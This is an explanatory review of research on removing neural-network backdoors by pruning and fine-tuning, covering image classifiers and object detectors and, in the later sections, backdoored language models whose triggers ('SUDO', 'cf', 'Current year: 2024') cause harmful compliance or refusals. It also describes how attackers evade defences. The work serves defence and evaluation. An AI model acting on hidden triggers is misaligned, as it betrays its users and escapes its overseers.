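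A defender who plants a backdoor knows its trigger and can therefore measure ASR exactly. This can expose coding errors and settings that are clearly too weak. However, success against one backdoor may not carry over to another. In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation each removed BadNets from all 11 networks that Xu and colleagues tested, but none of these methods removed Blend from any of eight networks.

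Even against the same trigger, a defence can give different results if the attacker trains the network differently. With the same architecture, BadNets trigger and amount of clean data, fine-tuning left an average ASR of 1.5% in BackdoorBench's networks and 36.9% in networks that Xu and colleagues trained with their own recipe. When they copied BackdoorBench's recipe, which uses more epochs and a lower learning rate, five of the six defences they tried removed the backdoor. Defenders rarely know how the attacker trained the suspect network, so they should test their defence on planted backdoors trained in several ways.

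Before the repair, the defender also has to check that the planted backdoor works. Three of the study's 11 WaNet networks started with an ASR of only 37% to 75%, although their ACC looked normal.

### The same defence on a network without a backdoor

A defence might lower a network's accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove, although researchers usually attribute the accuracy a backdoored network loses to the removal of its backdoor. To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues train each backdoored network alongside a twin with the same architecture, training schedule and random seed, but without the poisoned images. They then apply the same defence to both. They call the twin's drop in accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts.

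In BackdoorBench, the twins are the counterparts with at most ten poisoned images described earlier, and they count only if their ASR is below 5%. The table shows the points of ACC lost on CIFAR-10 with BadNets (negative values are gains), averaged over 11 pairs of networks. Neural Cleanse's averages cover only the eight pairs in which it removed the backdoor.

| Defence | Backdoored network | Twin | Difference |
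|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Neural attention distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |

On average, the backdoored networks lost 2.34 points and the twins 1.98, so most of the reported loss would have occurred without a backdoor. This share varies widely between defences. The twins lost almost nothing with fine-tuning, but with SAU and I-BAU they lost more than the backdoored networks did.

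The last column depends partly on the networks' starting accuracy, so it doesn't isolate the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. The backdoored networks began 2.06 points below their twins. For example, if a twin starts at 94%, a backdoored network starts at 92%, and a defence brings both to 91%, the twin loses three points and the backdoored network loses one. The difference of −2 then comes entirely from the starting levels.

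Comparing the final accuracies avoids this, but it attributes damage from the poisoning itself to the defence. The backdoored networks ended 2.42 points below their twins in final accuracy, whereas the difference in accuracy lost averages only 0.36 points. Xu and colleagues tried to resolve this by weakening networks without backdoors in two ways, with some wrong labels or with less training data, but the two tests implied corrections in opposite directions. Comparison with the twin therefore measures how much accuracy a defence removes from a harmless network, but it does not isolate the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor.

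### How clean data changes the apparent cost

Xu and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data used for fine-pruning. In this experiment, fine-pruning removed 30% of the channels in each of the larger layers. They used ten pairs of networks, though one backdoored run did not finish at three of the data amounts. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same networks without pruning, at a learning rate of 0.02.

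| Clean data | Fine-pruning: ACC lost by twin | Fine-pruning: ACC lost by backdoored network | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: ACC lost by twin | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 3.80 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 2% | 3.19 | 3.10 | 10 of 10 | 0.57 | 1 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 2.27 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 1.62 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
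| 20% | 1.21 | 1.04 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | −0.05 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both kinds of network, whatever the amount of data. As the data increased, the loss fell from almost four points to almost nothing, although the share of channels pruned stayed the same. Two studies that give the defender different amounts of data can therefore report very different accuracy losses for the same method. Each run lasted the same number of epochs, so a hundred times as much data also meant about a hundred times as many updates. Some of the improvement may come from this longer training.

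With 1% of the data, fine-tuning alone barely reduced accuracy but removed none of the backdoors. A small loss of accuracy can mean that the repair hardly changed the network.

### Corrections to earlier results

Some published repairs appear to raise accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to how BackdoorBench trains its networks. Training normally ends with a low learning rate, which lets the weights settle. For WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack, BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction for the end of training, so the rate never falls. Fine-tuning such a network during a defence completes its training, and the improvement is attributed to the defence.

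To test this, they swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets, changed nothing else, and found that the gains followed the schedule rather than the attack. Averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, the WaNet twins went from gaining 1.84 points to losing 0.78, while the BadNets twins went from losing 0.50 points to gaining 2.08.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers proposing defences in full and found two whose accuracy claims depended on this effect. One reported that accuracy on WaNet rose by 3.4% with a defence called CGD. When Xu and colleagues ran CGD on the twin, which had no backdoor to remove, accuracy rose by 2.43 points. With the normal schedule, it fell by 0.41 points.

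They also corrected their own results. Their program had given the defender the same images that the attacker had mislabelled, but with correct labels, which made the repairs unrealistically easy. With independently drawn images, the number of successful removals fell from 47 to 37 out of 48. Backdoored networks lost 0.02 points more accuracy than their twins, down from 1.05. Neither BackdoorBench's results nor the table of seven defences had this problem.

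### Backdoors that return after a repair

A repaired network can have a low ASR with the attacker's true trigger and still contain much of the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly retrained repaired networks on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger. This retraining quickly raised ASR for every practical defence they tested, and networks repaired with ANP regained about 82% on average. Networks that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same retraining, so the repaired networks must have retained something from the original attack.

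As a benchmark, Min and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored networks on images with the true trigger and correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average ASR was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after the retraining. A repair can therefore last, at least when the defender knows the trigger. Repairs that used reconstructed triggers did not last as well, which suggests that those triggers captured only part of the backdoor.

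Min and colleagues think the usual repairs leave the network too close to its original weights. They blended the weights of repaired and original networks in different proportions. After the usual repairs, the attack success rate passed 20% once the original weights made up more than about half of the blend, whereas after repairs that used the true trigger, it stayed low until they made up about 80%.

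The backdoor can also return without any change to the weights. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared how backdoor neurons respond to triggered images before and after a repair, using a measure that is 1 for the original backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. This measure stayed high in repaired networks even when the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero, and slightly altered triggers could reactivate the backdoor.

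Altered images can also fool networks without backdoors, so this result alone doesn't prove that a backdoor has survived. Min and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing repaired networks with clean ones. Their alterations raised ASR by an average of 66 percentage points on the repaired networks but had little effect on the clean ones. Alterations made for one defence worked less well against others, with an average ASR of 32%.

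These findings matter most to a defender who will keep training the network on other people's data, since that data could contain the trigger. Keeping pruned channels at zero during this training would stop them from coming back, but would not affect backdoor neurons that the pruning missed. Altered triggers are a risk even without further training.

Zhu and colleagues call for stronger defences. Min and colleagues propose one, path-aware minimisation, which fine-tunes with reconstructed triggers and pushes the weights further from those of the original network. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, average ASR was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after the retraining. The method did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5% and the repair lowered ACC by almost five points. Min and colleagues also used different settings for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender could not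 do without knowing the attack.

### Checks after a repair

1. Before pruning, set aside some clean images for the final test and use them for nothing else.
2. After any fine-tuning, confirm that each pruned channel still gives a constant output, whatever the image.
3. Compare ACC before and after the repair on the held-out images, and estimate the error of the difference. A network that no longer works at all can also have a low ASR.
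4. If a comparable network without a backdoor is available, run the same defence on it to see how much ACC it loses.
5. Plant several kinds of backdoor in comparable networks, including a patch, a faint overlay and a warp. Confirm that each one works, apply the defence with the settings used on the suspect network, and measure ASR without images of the target class.
6. Check whether those planted backdoors return after brief retraining or when the trigger changes slightly.
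7. Reconstruct triggers for every class of the repaired suspect network from scratch, without reusing the trigger that guided the pruning. An unusually small trigger is a reason to repair the network again, but finding none doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.
8. Repeat the tests after any later training, and measure ASR directly if the true trigger ever comes to light.

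## When pruning fails to remove a backdoor

Pruning can fail because the defender removes the wrong neurons, for instance when clean data is scarce or the reconstructed trigger is inaccurate. A better way of scoring neurons would fix that. Even with a perfect ranking, pruning can fail if there is no small set of neurons that the defender can remove to disable the backdoor while keeping the rest of the network working.

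### Neurons that clean inputs also need

Suppose 20 neurons carry a backdoor, and ASR stays at 100% until the defender has removed 15 of them. If clean inputs don't use these neurons, removing 15 doesn't lower ACC. But if removing each one lowers ACC by half a point, disabling the backdoor lowers it by 7.5 points. A defender who allows a loss of only four points has to stop after eight neurons, with ASR still at 100%.

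Liu and colleagues deliberately built an attack with this property in 2018. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Poisoning* that the property also arises without deliberate design when the attacker poisons only correctly labelled examples. They worked with spiking neural networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and emit a pulse when the total passes a threshold. The inputs were event recordings, which list when each pixel became brighter or darker. The trigger changes the timing of these events but not their number at any pixel. In five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture, at least one version of the trigger reached an ASR of 100%.

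Riaño and colleagues then ran fine-pruning without the fine-tuning stage. They removed neurons from the layer before the classifier, starting with those that fired least on 2,000 clean recordings, and stopped once ACC had fallen by four points. The table shows how much ASR fell, as a fraction, with the standard error over three runs.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
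| Handwritten digits | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Hand gestures | 0.25 ± 0.14 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Objects from CIFAR-10 | 0.12 ± 0.11 | 0.28 ± 0.27 |

The largest drop, 0.28, is about the average that would result if pruning removed most of the backdoor from one of three networks and none from the other two. ACC fell by four or five points in all six cases, so it could not be used to tell which repairs had worked.

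Riaño and colleagues argue that pruning fails against a clean-label attack because the attack doesn't modify the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use. That can't be the whole reason, because BadNets also acts only through the training data, and pruning often removes it. Correct labels don't guarantee that a backdoor survives either. In Wu and Wang's tests on image classifiers, full fine-pruning brought the attack success rate of both clean-label attacks below 4%.

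Two details of the experiment may matter more. Riaño and colleagues trained the networks on clean data first and introduced poisoned examples only afterwards, so the backdoor could use features the networks had already learned. Their ranking also averaged each neuron's firing over time, but the trigger changes only timing, so the ranking may have missed neurons that the defender could have removed safely. Ranking neurons by their response to the real trigger would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

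Checking the recordings themselves worked better. A detector that measures how events are spread over time caught every recording with either of the two stronger triggers, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 93% to 94% of those with the weakest trigger. However, its measurements were chosen to suit these triggers, and an attacker who knew the measurements might avoid detection.

Semantic backdoors should be at least as hard to prune. Their trigger is a natural feature of the scene, such as the colour of a car, instead of an added pattern. An attacker might label red cars as trucks. The network needs the neurons that respond to red and those that respond to cars to classify ordinary images, so removing either group would reduce its accuracy. Pruning could still succeed if a few neurons responded only to red cars.

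Such a backdoor is also hard to measure. If 30 of 10,000 test images show red cars, misclassifying all 30 lowers ACC by only 0.3 points. The defender can't add the trigger to other images to measure ASR, and a search for a small added pattern may never find it. A defender who suspects a particular feature could collect correctly labelled examples of it and fine-tune the network on them.

### Object detectors

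An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a score for every class. It reports a box only if a score passes a threshold. An attacker can make the detector misclassify an object that carries the trigger or omit it from the results.

For a misclassification attack, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered objects that the detector reports as the target class. For a disappearance attack, it is the share that the detector no longer reports as their true class. A detector too damaged to report anything would therefore have an ASR of 0% for misclassification and 100% for disappearance, whether or not the backdoor remained.

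Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, raised the pruning level from 10% to 90% in three object detectors. The attack success rate (ASR) fell below 50% only at pruning levels above 50% for one detector, 60% for another and 70% for the third. By then, performance on clean images had dropped severely. Against disappearance attacks, ASR rose as they pruned more.

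They also measured the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds and classifies correctly, to distinguish a repaired detector from one that had collapsed. Heavy pruning did not raise this rate. The next table gives median results with 500 clean images for everyday scenes and 100 for traffic signs. Clean performance is relative to the detector before the repair, and the true detection rate covers only misclassification attacks.

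| Dataset and repair | Clean performance | True detection rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, pruning | 72% | 3% | 97% |
| Scenes, fine-tuning | 98% | 10% | 95% |
| Scenes, pruning then fine-tuning | 97% | 9% | 95% |
| Scenes, adversarial fine-tuning | 90% | 68% | 16% |
| Signs, pruning | 102% | 13% | 87% |
| Signs, fine-tuning | 105% | 36% | 72% |
| Signs, pruning then fine-tuning | 107% | 35% | 75% |
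| Signs, adversarial fine-tuning | 91% | 86% | 4% |

Pruning before fine-tuning was no better than fine-tuning alone. But in tests by Xu and colleagues on image classifiers, pruning made gentle fine-tuning effective.

Adversarial fine-tuning is Dunnett and colleagues' own method. It takes an object in a clean image and searches for a small change inside its box that either pushes a wrong class above the threshold or pushes every class below it. It then trains the detector to find the object correctly despite the change. Besides the usual loss, each box that matches the object adds a penalty:

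softplus(τ − *s*ₜ) + softplus(*s*ₒ − τ), where softplus(*z*) = log(1 + *e*ᶻ)

Here τ is the threshold, *s*ₜ is the score of the true class and *s*ₒ is the highest score of any other class. The first part raises the true class's score above the threshold, and the second keeps the other classes' scores below it.

This worked much better against misclassification than against disappearance. On everyday scenes, the median attack success rate was 13% for misclassification and 38% for disappearance. On traffic signs, the rates were 1% and 25%. The extra penalty had raised the disappearance rate on traffic signs from 14%. Some of these disappearances are probably ordinary misses, since a detector without a backdoor also overlooks objects.

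### Attackers who edit the weights

When an attacker poisons the training data, training determines which neurons carry the backdoor. An attacker who supplies the finished network can change its weights directly and so influence which neurons carry it. They can also test the network against a known pruning method before releasing it.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) tested handcrafted backdoors and backdoors from poisoned training data against fine-pruning, with accuracy loss limited to 5%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that remained. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

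| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned training data | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| SVHN, random pattern | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 98% | 81% |

Fine-pruning failed in every case, and on CIFAR-10 it did even worse against backdoors added by poisoning than against those added by editing the weights. The results show how weak this form of pruning can be, but they don't show that editing the weights always makes a backdoor harder to prune.

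Fine-tuning for five epochs lowered the attack success rate of the edited networks by about 11% at most. The backdoors survived partly because they used neurons near the output that were inactive on clean data, so fine-tuning barely changed the weights leading to them. Fine-pruning targets such neurons, but in this test it was applied only to convolutional filters. Also pruning the fully connected layers might have made the combination of pruning and fine-tuning more effective, at least until an attacker adapted to it.

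Hong and colleagues also found no outliers in the weights that would reliably identify an edited network. Adding random noise to the weights or limiting their size left the backdoors more than 98% effective.

### Can any defence be complete?

Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop every backdoor. A neural network can approximate any function, so in principle it can contain any hidden behaviour. An attacker who knows the defence can design around it, just as a programmer can hide malicious code from a known scanner. They contrast this attacker, who can change millions of weights by any amount, with one who makes adversarial images and may change perhaps a thousand pixels by a few per cent each.

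Hong and colleagues support the argument with the result that verifying a network's behaviour is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. But this result is about exact answers in the worst case, and a defence can work on most real networks without verifying them. Hong and colleagues also expect that, for any single backdoored network, some defence can detect the backdoor. They don't claim to have proved either statement.

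A defender can also remove a backdoor without finding it. Hong and colleagues accept that fine-tuning always succeeds if it continues long enough, because it then amounts to training a new network. This takes far more clean data than most defenders have, so the argument applies mainly to repairs made with little clean data.

One proposed defence is to control how the network is trained. A supplier could attach a cryptographic proof that training followed the customer's instructions exactly. In 2022 this was not practical, partly because hardware introduces small random differences into the calculations. The proof would also help only if the customer had specified clean training data, since a proof of correct training on poisoned data would be just as valid.

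### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in one simple kind of network, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who reads every weight. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) try to extend this result to modern classifiers.

The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random instead of trained. The defender has to decide which of two distributions the weights of each hidden neuron came from:

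*N*(0, *I*) or *N*(0, *I* + θνν*ᵀ*)

The first distribution is an ordinary normal distribution. The second varies slightly more in one secret direction ν, which involves only a few of the inputs, and θ sets how much more. If θ and the other settings are suitable, no efficient test can reliably tell the two apart. This result depends on the unproved but widely used assumption that certain hidden groups in random graphs are hard to find. The best efficient test's advantage over guessing shrinks as the network grows, though more slowly than cryptographers usually require.

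The proof implies that no score a defender can quickly calculate from the weights and clean data will reliably mark more neurons in these networks when they contain a backdoor. If one did, counting the marked neurons would be a test for the backdoor, which contradicts the proof. The number of neurons pruned and the loss of ACC must therefore look about the same with and without a backdoor.

A defender could treat every network as suspect and disable a backdoor without learning that there was one, so the proof does not imply that the backdoor survives. The proof does not determine the attack success rate (ASR), because only someone with the trigger can measure it.

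For trained networks, Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that detection is impractical. Training gives the weights an unknown distribution, and the backdoor's direction follows a difference between two classes that the network needs for its ordinary task. Because that direction isn't random, a defender could estimate it. The conjecture also assumes that the defender can't train a clean network for comparison.

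Eggen and colleagues mention another 2026 paper, by Choudhary and colleagues, that offers a proof for already trained classifiers. The proof uses a clean network for comparison, made by adding random noise to the original network's weights, but Eggen and colleagues object that such a network would not occur naturally.

Eggen and colleagues tested their attack on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using 16 pairs of classes from four datasets. Each backdoor makes the network classify triggered images of one class as another. They pruned each network until its accuracy had fallen by 5%. The table shows ASR for five of the pairs and the average for all 16. It also shows results for a network without the backdoor, tested on the same triggered images.

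| Network and pair of classes | No backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 93% |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes to debris | 27% | 88% | 99% |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast to basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% |
| Transformer, lymphocyte to monocyte | 25% | 98% | 44% |
| Transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 93% | 88% |

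The triggers worked about half the time even on networks without the backdoor, so a perfect repair would still leave a high attack success rate. For cars and trucks, the backdoor added only four points. The fairest measure of pruning is how much of the increase from the backdoor, the difference between the first two columns, it removed. Pruning usually failed by this measure, removing 5 of 40 points on average, but it removed 54 of 73 for lymphocytes and monocytes.

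The backdoor also noticeably lowered ACC, although Eggen and colleagues describe the loss as negligible. On ResNet-18, planting the backdoor lowered ACC by up to 9 points, and pruning lowered it by another 4 to 11. A defender might notice that such a network does worse than similar networks. The transformer lost at most 3 points from planting the backdoor.

As with the handcrafted backdoors, long enough retraining would remove this one. Eggen and colleagues fine-tuned for only five epochs, which did not.

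### What this means for adversarial and Shapley scores

None of these four studies tested ANP or ShapPruning. They pruned neurons mainly by their activity on clean inputs, so the failures they found don't necessarily apply to those two methods.

ANP can prune neurons that are active on clean images if the network works without them, so it may do better when the backdoor and normal classification share only some neurons. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' tests of an attack that makes poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. ANP left most of that backdoor in place, but reconstructive neuron pruning removed it, so ANP must have picked the wrong neurons.

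Li and colleagues' method badly damaged accuracy in some cases where an attacker had poisoned very few images, and they suspected that the backdoor and the normal task shared neurons. Perturbing neurons or estimating their Shapley values can't separate two functions that depend on exactly the same neurons, but how often this happens with real backdoors is still unknown.

ShapPruning also has to find a trigger, which can be difficult. Neural Cleanse, which uses a similar search, identified the target label for none of the 16 pairs of classes tested by Eggen and colleagues. This is unsurprising, because it looks for a pattern that works on images of every class, and each of these backdoors was built for only one. Neural Cleanse couldn't represent the trigger in the spiking convolutional networks, because it searched only for patterns that stay constant over time. When Riaño and colleagues let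 the search vary over time, it recovered a short burst of events much like their strongest trigger. With this change, a defender could try Shapley scores on these networks.

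## Ablating neurons, attention heads and edges in language models

Attackers can also plant backdoors in language models, which write text instead of choosing a class. A defender can remove parts of a language model much as they would remove parts of an image classifier, but the parts are different, and it is harder to tell whether the repair has worked.

### A transformer as a graph of components

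Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For every token it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which each layer updates. A layer has several attention heads, which gather information from the current and earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. If *h*ᵢ is the hidden state after layer *i*, then

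*h*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ₋₁ + the outputs of the layer's attention heads + the output of its MLP

Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, every component receives the sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier components. A defender can therefore treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. GPT-2 Small (2019) has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Its graph has 158 nodes, including the input and output, and 11,611 edges.

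Removing an attention head removes its output from the input to every later component, while cutting an edge removes it from the input to only one. If a head contributes to both the backdoor and ordinary writing, the defender can therefore keep most of its connections. But an edge has no weights of its own to set to zero, so every time the model runs, the defender has to replace the head's term in the sum that forms the later component's input.

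### What changes when the output is text

A defender can search for a trigger for each class in an image classifier and check whether any trigger is unusually small. A language model that writes freely has no fixed list of target labels to search. Its backdoor might make it refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. Triggers are also harder to search for because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed gradually.

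To measure the attack success rate (ASR), researchers must decide which responses count as successes. If the attacker wants one fixed sentence, researchers can search the responses for it. Harmful answers require a judgment about each response, and researchers usually use another model to make it.

One advantage of working with language models is that the defender may already have examples of the bad behaviour, such as toxic posts. But for a backdoor, the useful examples contain the trigger, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have them.

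### Cutting edges

Li, Davies and Nadeau proposed targeted edge ablation in 2023 as a way to remove unwanted behaviour using a small set of examples. Each edge gets a mask *w* between 0 and 1. If the edge runs from component A to component B, then B receives

*w* · *v* + (1 − *w*) · μ

where *v* is A's actual output and μ is a fixed replacement. All masks start at 1, and the defender adjusts them to minimise

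*L*(ordinary text) − α · *L*(bad examples) + λ · *R*

The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, and the second makes it worse at predicting the bad examples. *R* penalises cutting edges, and its weight λ grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that work and then restores the edges that did not need cutting. At the end, the defender rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

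The paper's formula for *R* in the GPT-2 test is the sum of the masks, which would reward cuts instead of penalising them. *R* was probably meant to be the sum of 1 − *w*, because the given formula contradicts the paper's text, and the paper's formula for a smaller test on MNIST does penalise cuts.

The replacement μ can be zero or the component's average output on the training text. Suppose one number in a head's output is always between 4 and 6 on ordinary text, with an average of 5. Later components have never received a zero there, so zero ablation may disturb them. Mean ablation sends them a 5, which removes the information in the signal but keeps its usual level. If the trigger raises the number to 12, mean ablation also blocks that increase.

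For the GPT-2 test, Li, Davies and Nadeau used 10,000 samples of web pages as ordinary text and highly toxic posts from the forum 4chan as bad examples. They also tried fine-tuning on the first two terms of the objective, and task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. They measured toxicity with a classifier that scores the model's completions of toxic prompts from 0 to 1.

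| Repair | Toxicity | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| 12 edges cut, zero ablation | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut, mean ablation | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |

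Cutting 12 edges, about one in a thousand, lowered toxicity by more than a quarter and barely affected the model's performance on ordinary text. Fine-tuning removed almost all the toxicity but made the model much worse at continuing ordinary text after a toxic passage.

The cuts had little effect on the loss on toxic text, which the search was meant to raise. The loss was 4.954 before any cuts, 5.027 with 12 cuts and 4.895 with 84. The edited models wrote less toxic text but predicted toxic text about as well as before.

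The MNIST test came closer to removing a behaviour completely. With 30 examples of one digit, the search cut about 400 of 38,000 edges in a small network. Accuracy on that digit fell from nearly perfect to 21%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on the others fell only from 99% to 97%.

Li, Davies and Nadeau suggested using the method on backdoors but did not test this. The defender would have to replace the toxic posts with triggered inputs and the attacker's responses, so the method as proposed can't remove an unknown backdoor.

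### Finding the attention heads that carry a backdoor

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores attention heads by whether they can set off the backdoor. It appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 under the title *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

Backdoors were planted in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by fine-tuning each on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model label world news as sport when the text contained a trigger sentence. Another made it refuse any request that began with "Current year: 2024", and a third made it answer harmful requests containing the word "SUDO".

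To score the heads, the defender:

1. Runs triggered inputs through the model and averages each head's output at the last token.
2. Runs clean inputs through the model, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1.
3. Measures how much this raises the probability of the backdoor response.

In symbols, the score of a head is

average over clean *x* of [ *P*(backdoor response | *x*, head replaced) − *P*(backdoor response | *x*) ]

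The defender then sets the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero.

This avoids the problem that Shapley values address in image classifiers, where removing one of two redundant neurons has no effect. If either of two heads can set off the backdoor, both get high scores. But if the backdoor needs signals from both heads at once, replacing one at a time may reveal neither.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues report that removing about 3% of the heads can lower ASR by over 90%, but this does not hold for all their backdoors. With 32 heads removed, about 3% of those in Llama-2-7B, the refusal backdoor still had an ASR of 69.5% on that model and 90.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are from the paper, as quoted in a LessWrong replication, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*.

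Subtracting the heads' combined signal worked better than removing the heads. Yu, Zhou and colleagues summed the top heads' average outputs on triggered inputs to form a "backdoor vector". Subtracting this vector from the hidden state at a single layer lowered ASR to as little as 0.39%, and adding it on clean inputs activated the backdoor almost every time. Both repairs require triggered examples to compute the averages.

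Some backdoors may also lie outside the attention heads. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) replaced whole components and found that the MLPs mattered most to the backdoor.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a component controls the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch to French, and scored each internal feature by a gradient-based estimate of its contribution to French output. Some features in late layers scored highly because they help the model write French, but changing them did not control the backdoor. A defender should therefore confirm any ranking by removing the components and testing the model.

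### Learning which neurons to remove

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, learn masks for all neurons together. They count each output of a weight matrix as a neuron, in attention heads as well as MLPs. One mask selects a clean network, and another selects a small circuit that can produce the backdoor behaviour by itself. The loss for the clean network is

ℓ(*C*(*x*), *G*(*x*)) + ℓ(*C*(*x* with the trigger), *G*(*x*))

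where *G* is the original model, *C* is the clean network and ℓ measures the difference between their responses. The clean network should respond to a triggered input as the original responds to the same input without the trigger. Further terms encourage the clean network to keep most neurons, the backdoor circuit to use few, and the two to overlap as little as possible.

SafeSeek uses masks of exactly 0 or 1 throughout training, whereas adversarial neuron pruning rounds its masks only at the end. Rounding has no useful gradient, so SafeSeek ignores the rounding step when calculating how to adjust the masks. Training uses 100 examples and takes about half an hour.

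The table shows ASR before and after removing the neurons left out of the clean network. A three-word nonsense phrase triggers the refusal backdoor, "cf" triggers the jailbreak backdoor, and text written as poetry triggers the mislabelling backdoor. Yu, Fu and colleagues did not use the new datasets to plant the backdoor or train the masks.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR, original dataset | ASR, new dataset |
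|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mislabelling | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, mislabelling | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

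Scores on three general benchmarks fell by at most 3.3 points. For the refusal backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B, Yu, Fu and colleagues also checked what the model wrote instead of refusing. The overlap in wording between its answers to triggered inputs and the reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, close to the model's 50.1% before they planted the backdoor.

The worst result, 30.1%, was for the poetry trigger. A model must also recognise poetic style in ordinary use, as with semantic triggers in images, so this backdoor may be harder to separate from its normal behaviour. But the method did much better against the same kind of trigger on Qwen3-8B.

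Masking attention heads instead of neurons was less effective. On Llama-3.1-8B, it removed 3.6% of the heads and left the refusal backdoor with an ASR of 14.4% on the new dataset. Another variant, which did not keep the masks at exactly 0 or 1 during training, brought ASR to 0%, but the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems also fell from 72.5% to 0%.

SafeSeek can't repair an unknown backdoor, because the defender has to add the trigger to the training examples.

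### Whether the backdoor has its own components

Yu, Fu and colleagues' results suggest that backdoors share circuits with ordinary abilities, although they conclude that the circuits are separate. For the refusal backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit that can produce the backdoor by itself contains about 1.7% of the neurons. The part it shares with the clean network contains 1.70% of the neurons, so almost the whole circuit is shared. On Qwen3-8B, the figures are 6.8% and 6.75%.

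This is consistent with the success of the repair. A circuit that can produce a behaviour by itself needs every step from input to output, including ordinary steps such as forming words. A defender can stop the behaviour by interrupting the circuit at some point, which may take far fewer neurons. Li, Davies and Nadeau make the same distinction between finding a circuit and disabling it.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* also found shared components, in models with 1 to 24 billion weights. Their backdoors, planted during the initial training, made them switch language. The heads that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally encode the output language, with a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43. At these values, two groups of ten heads would share three to six.

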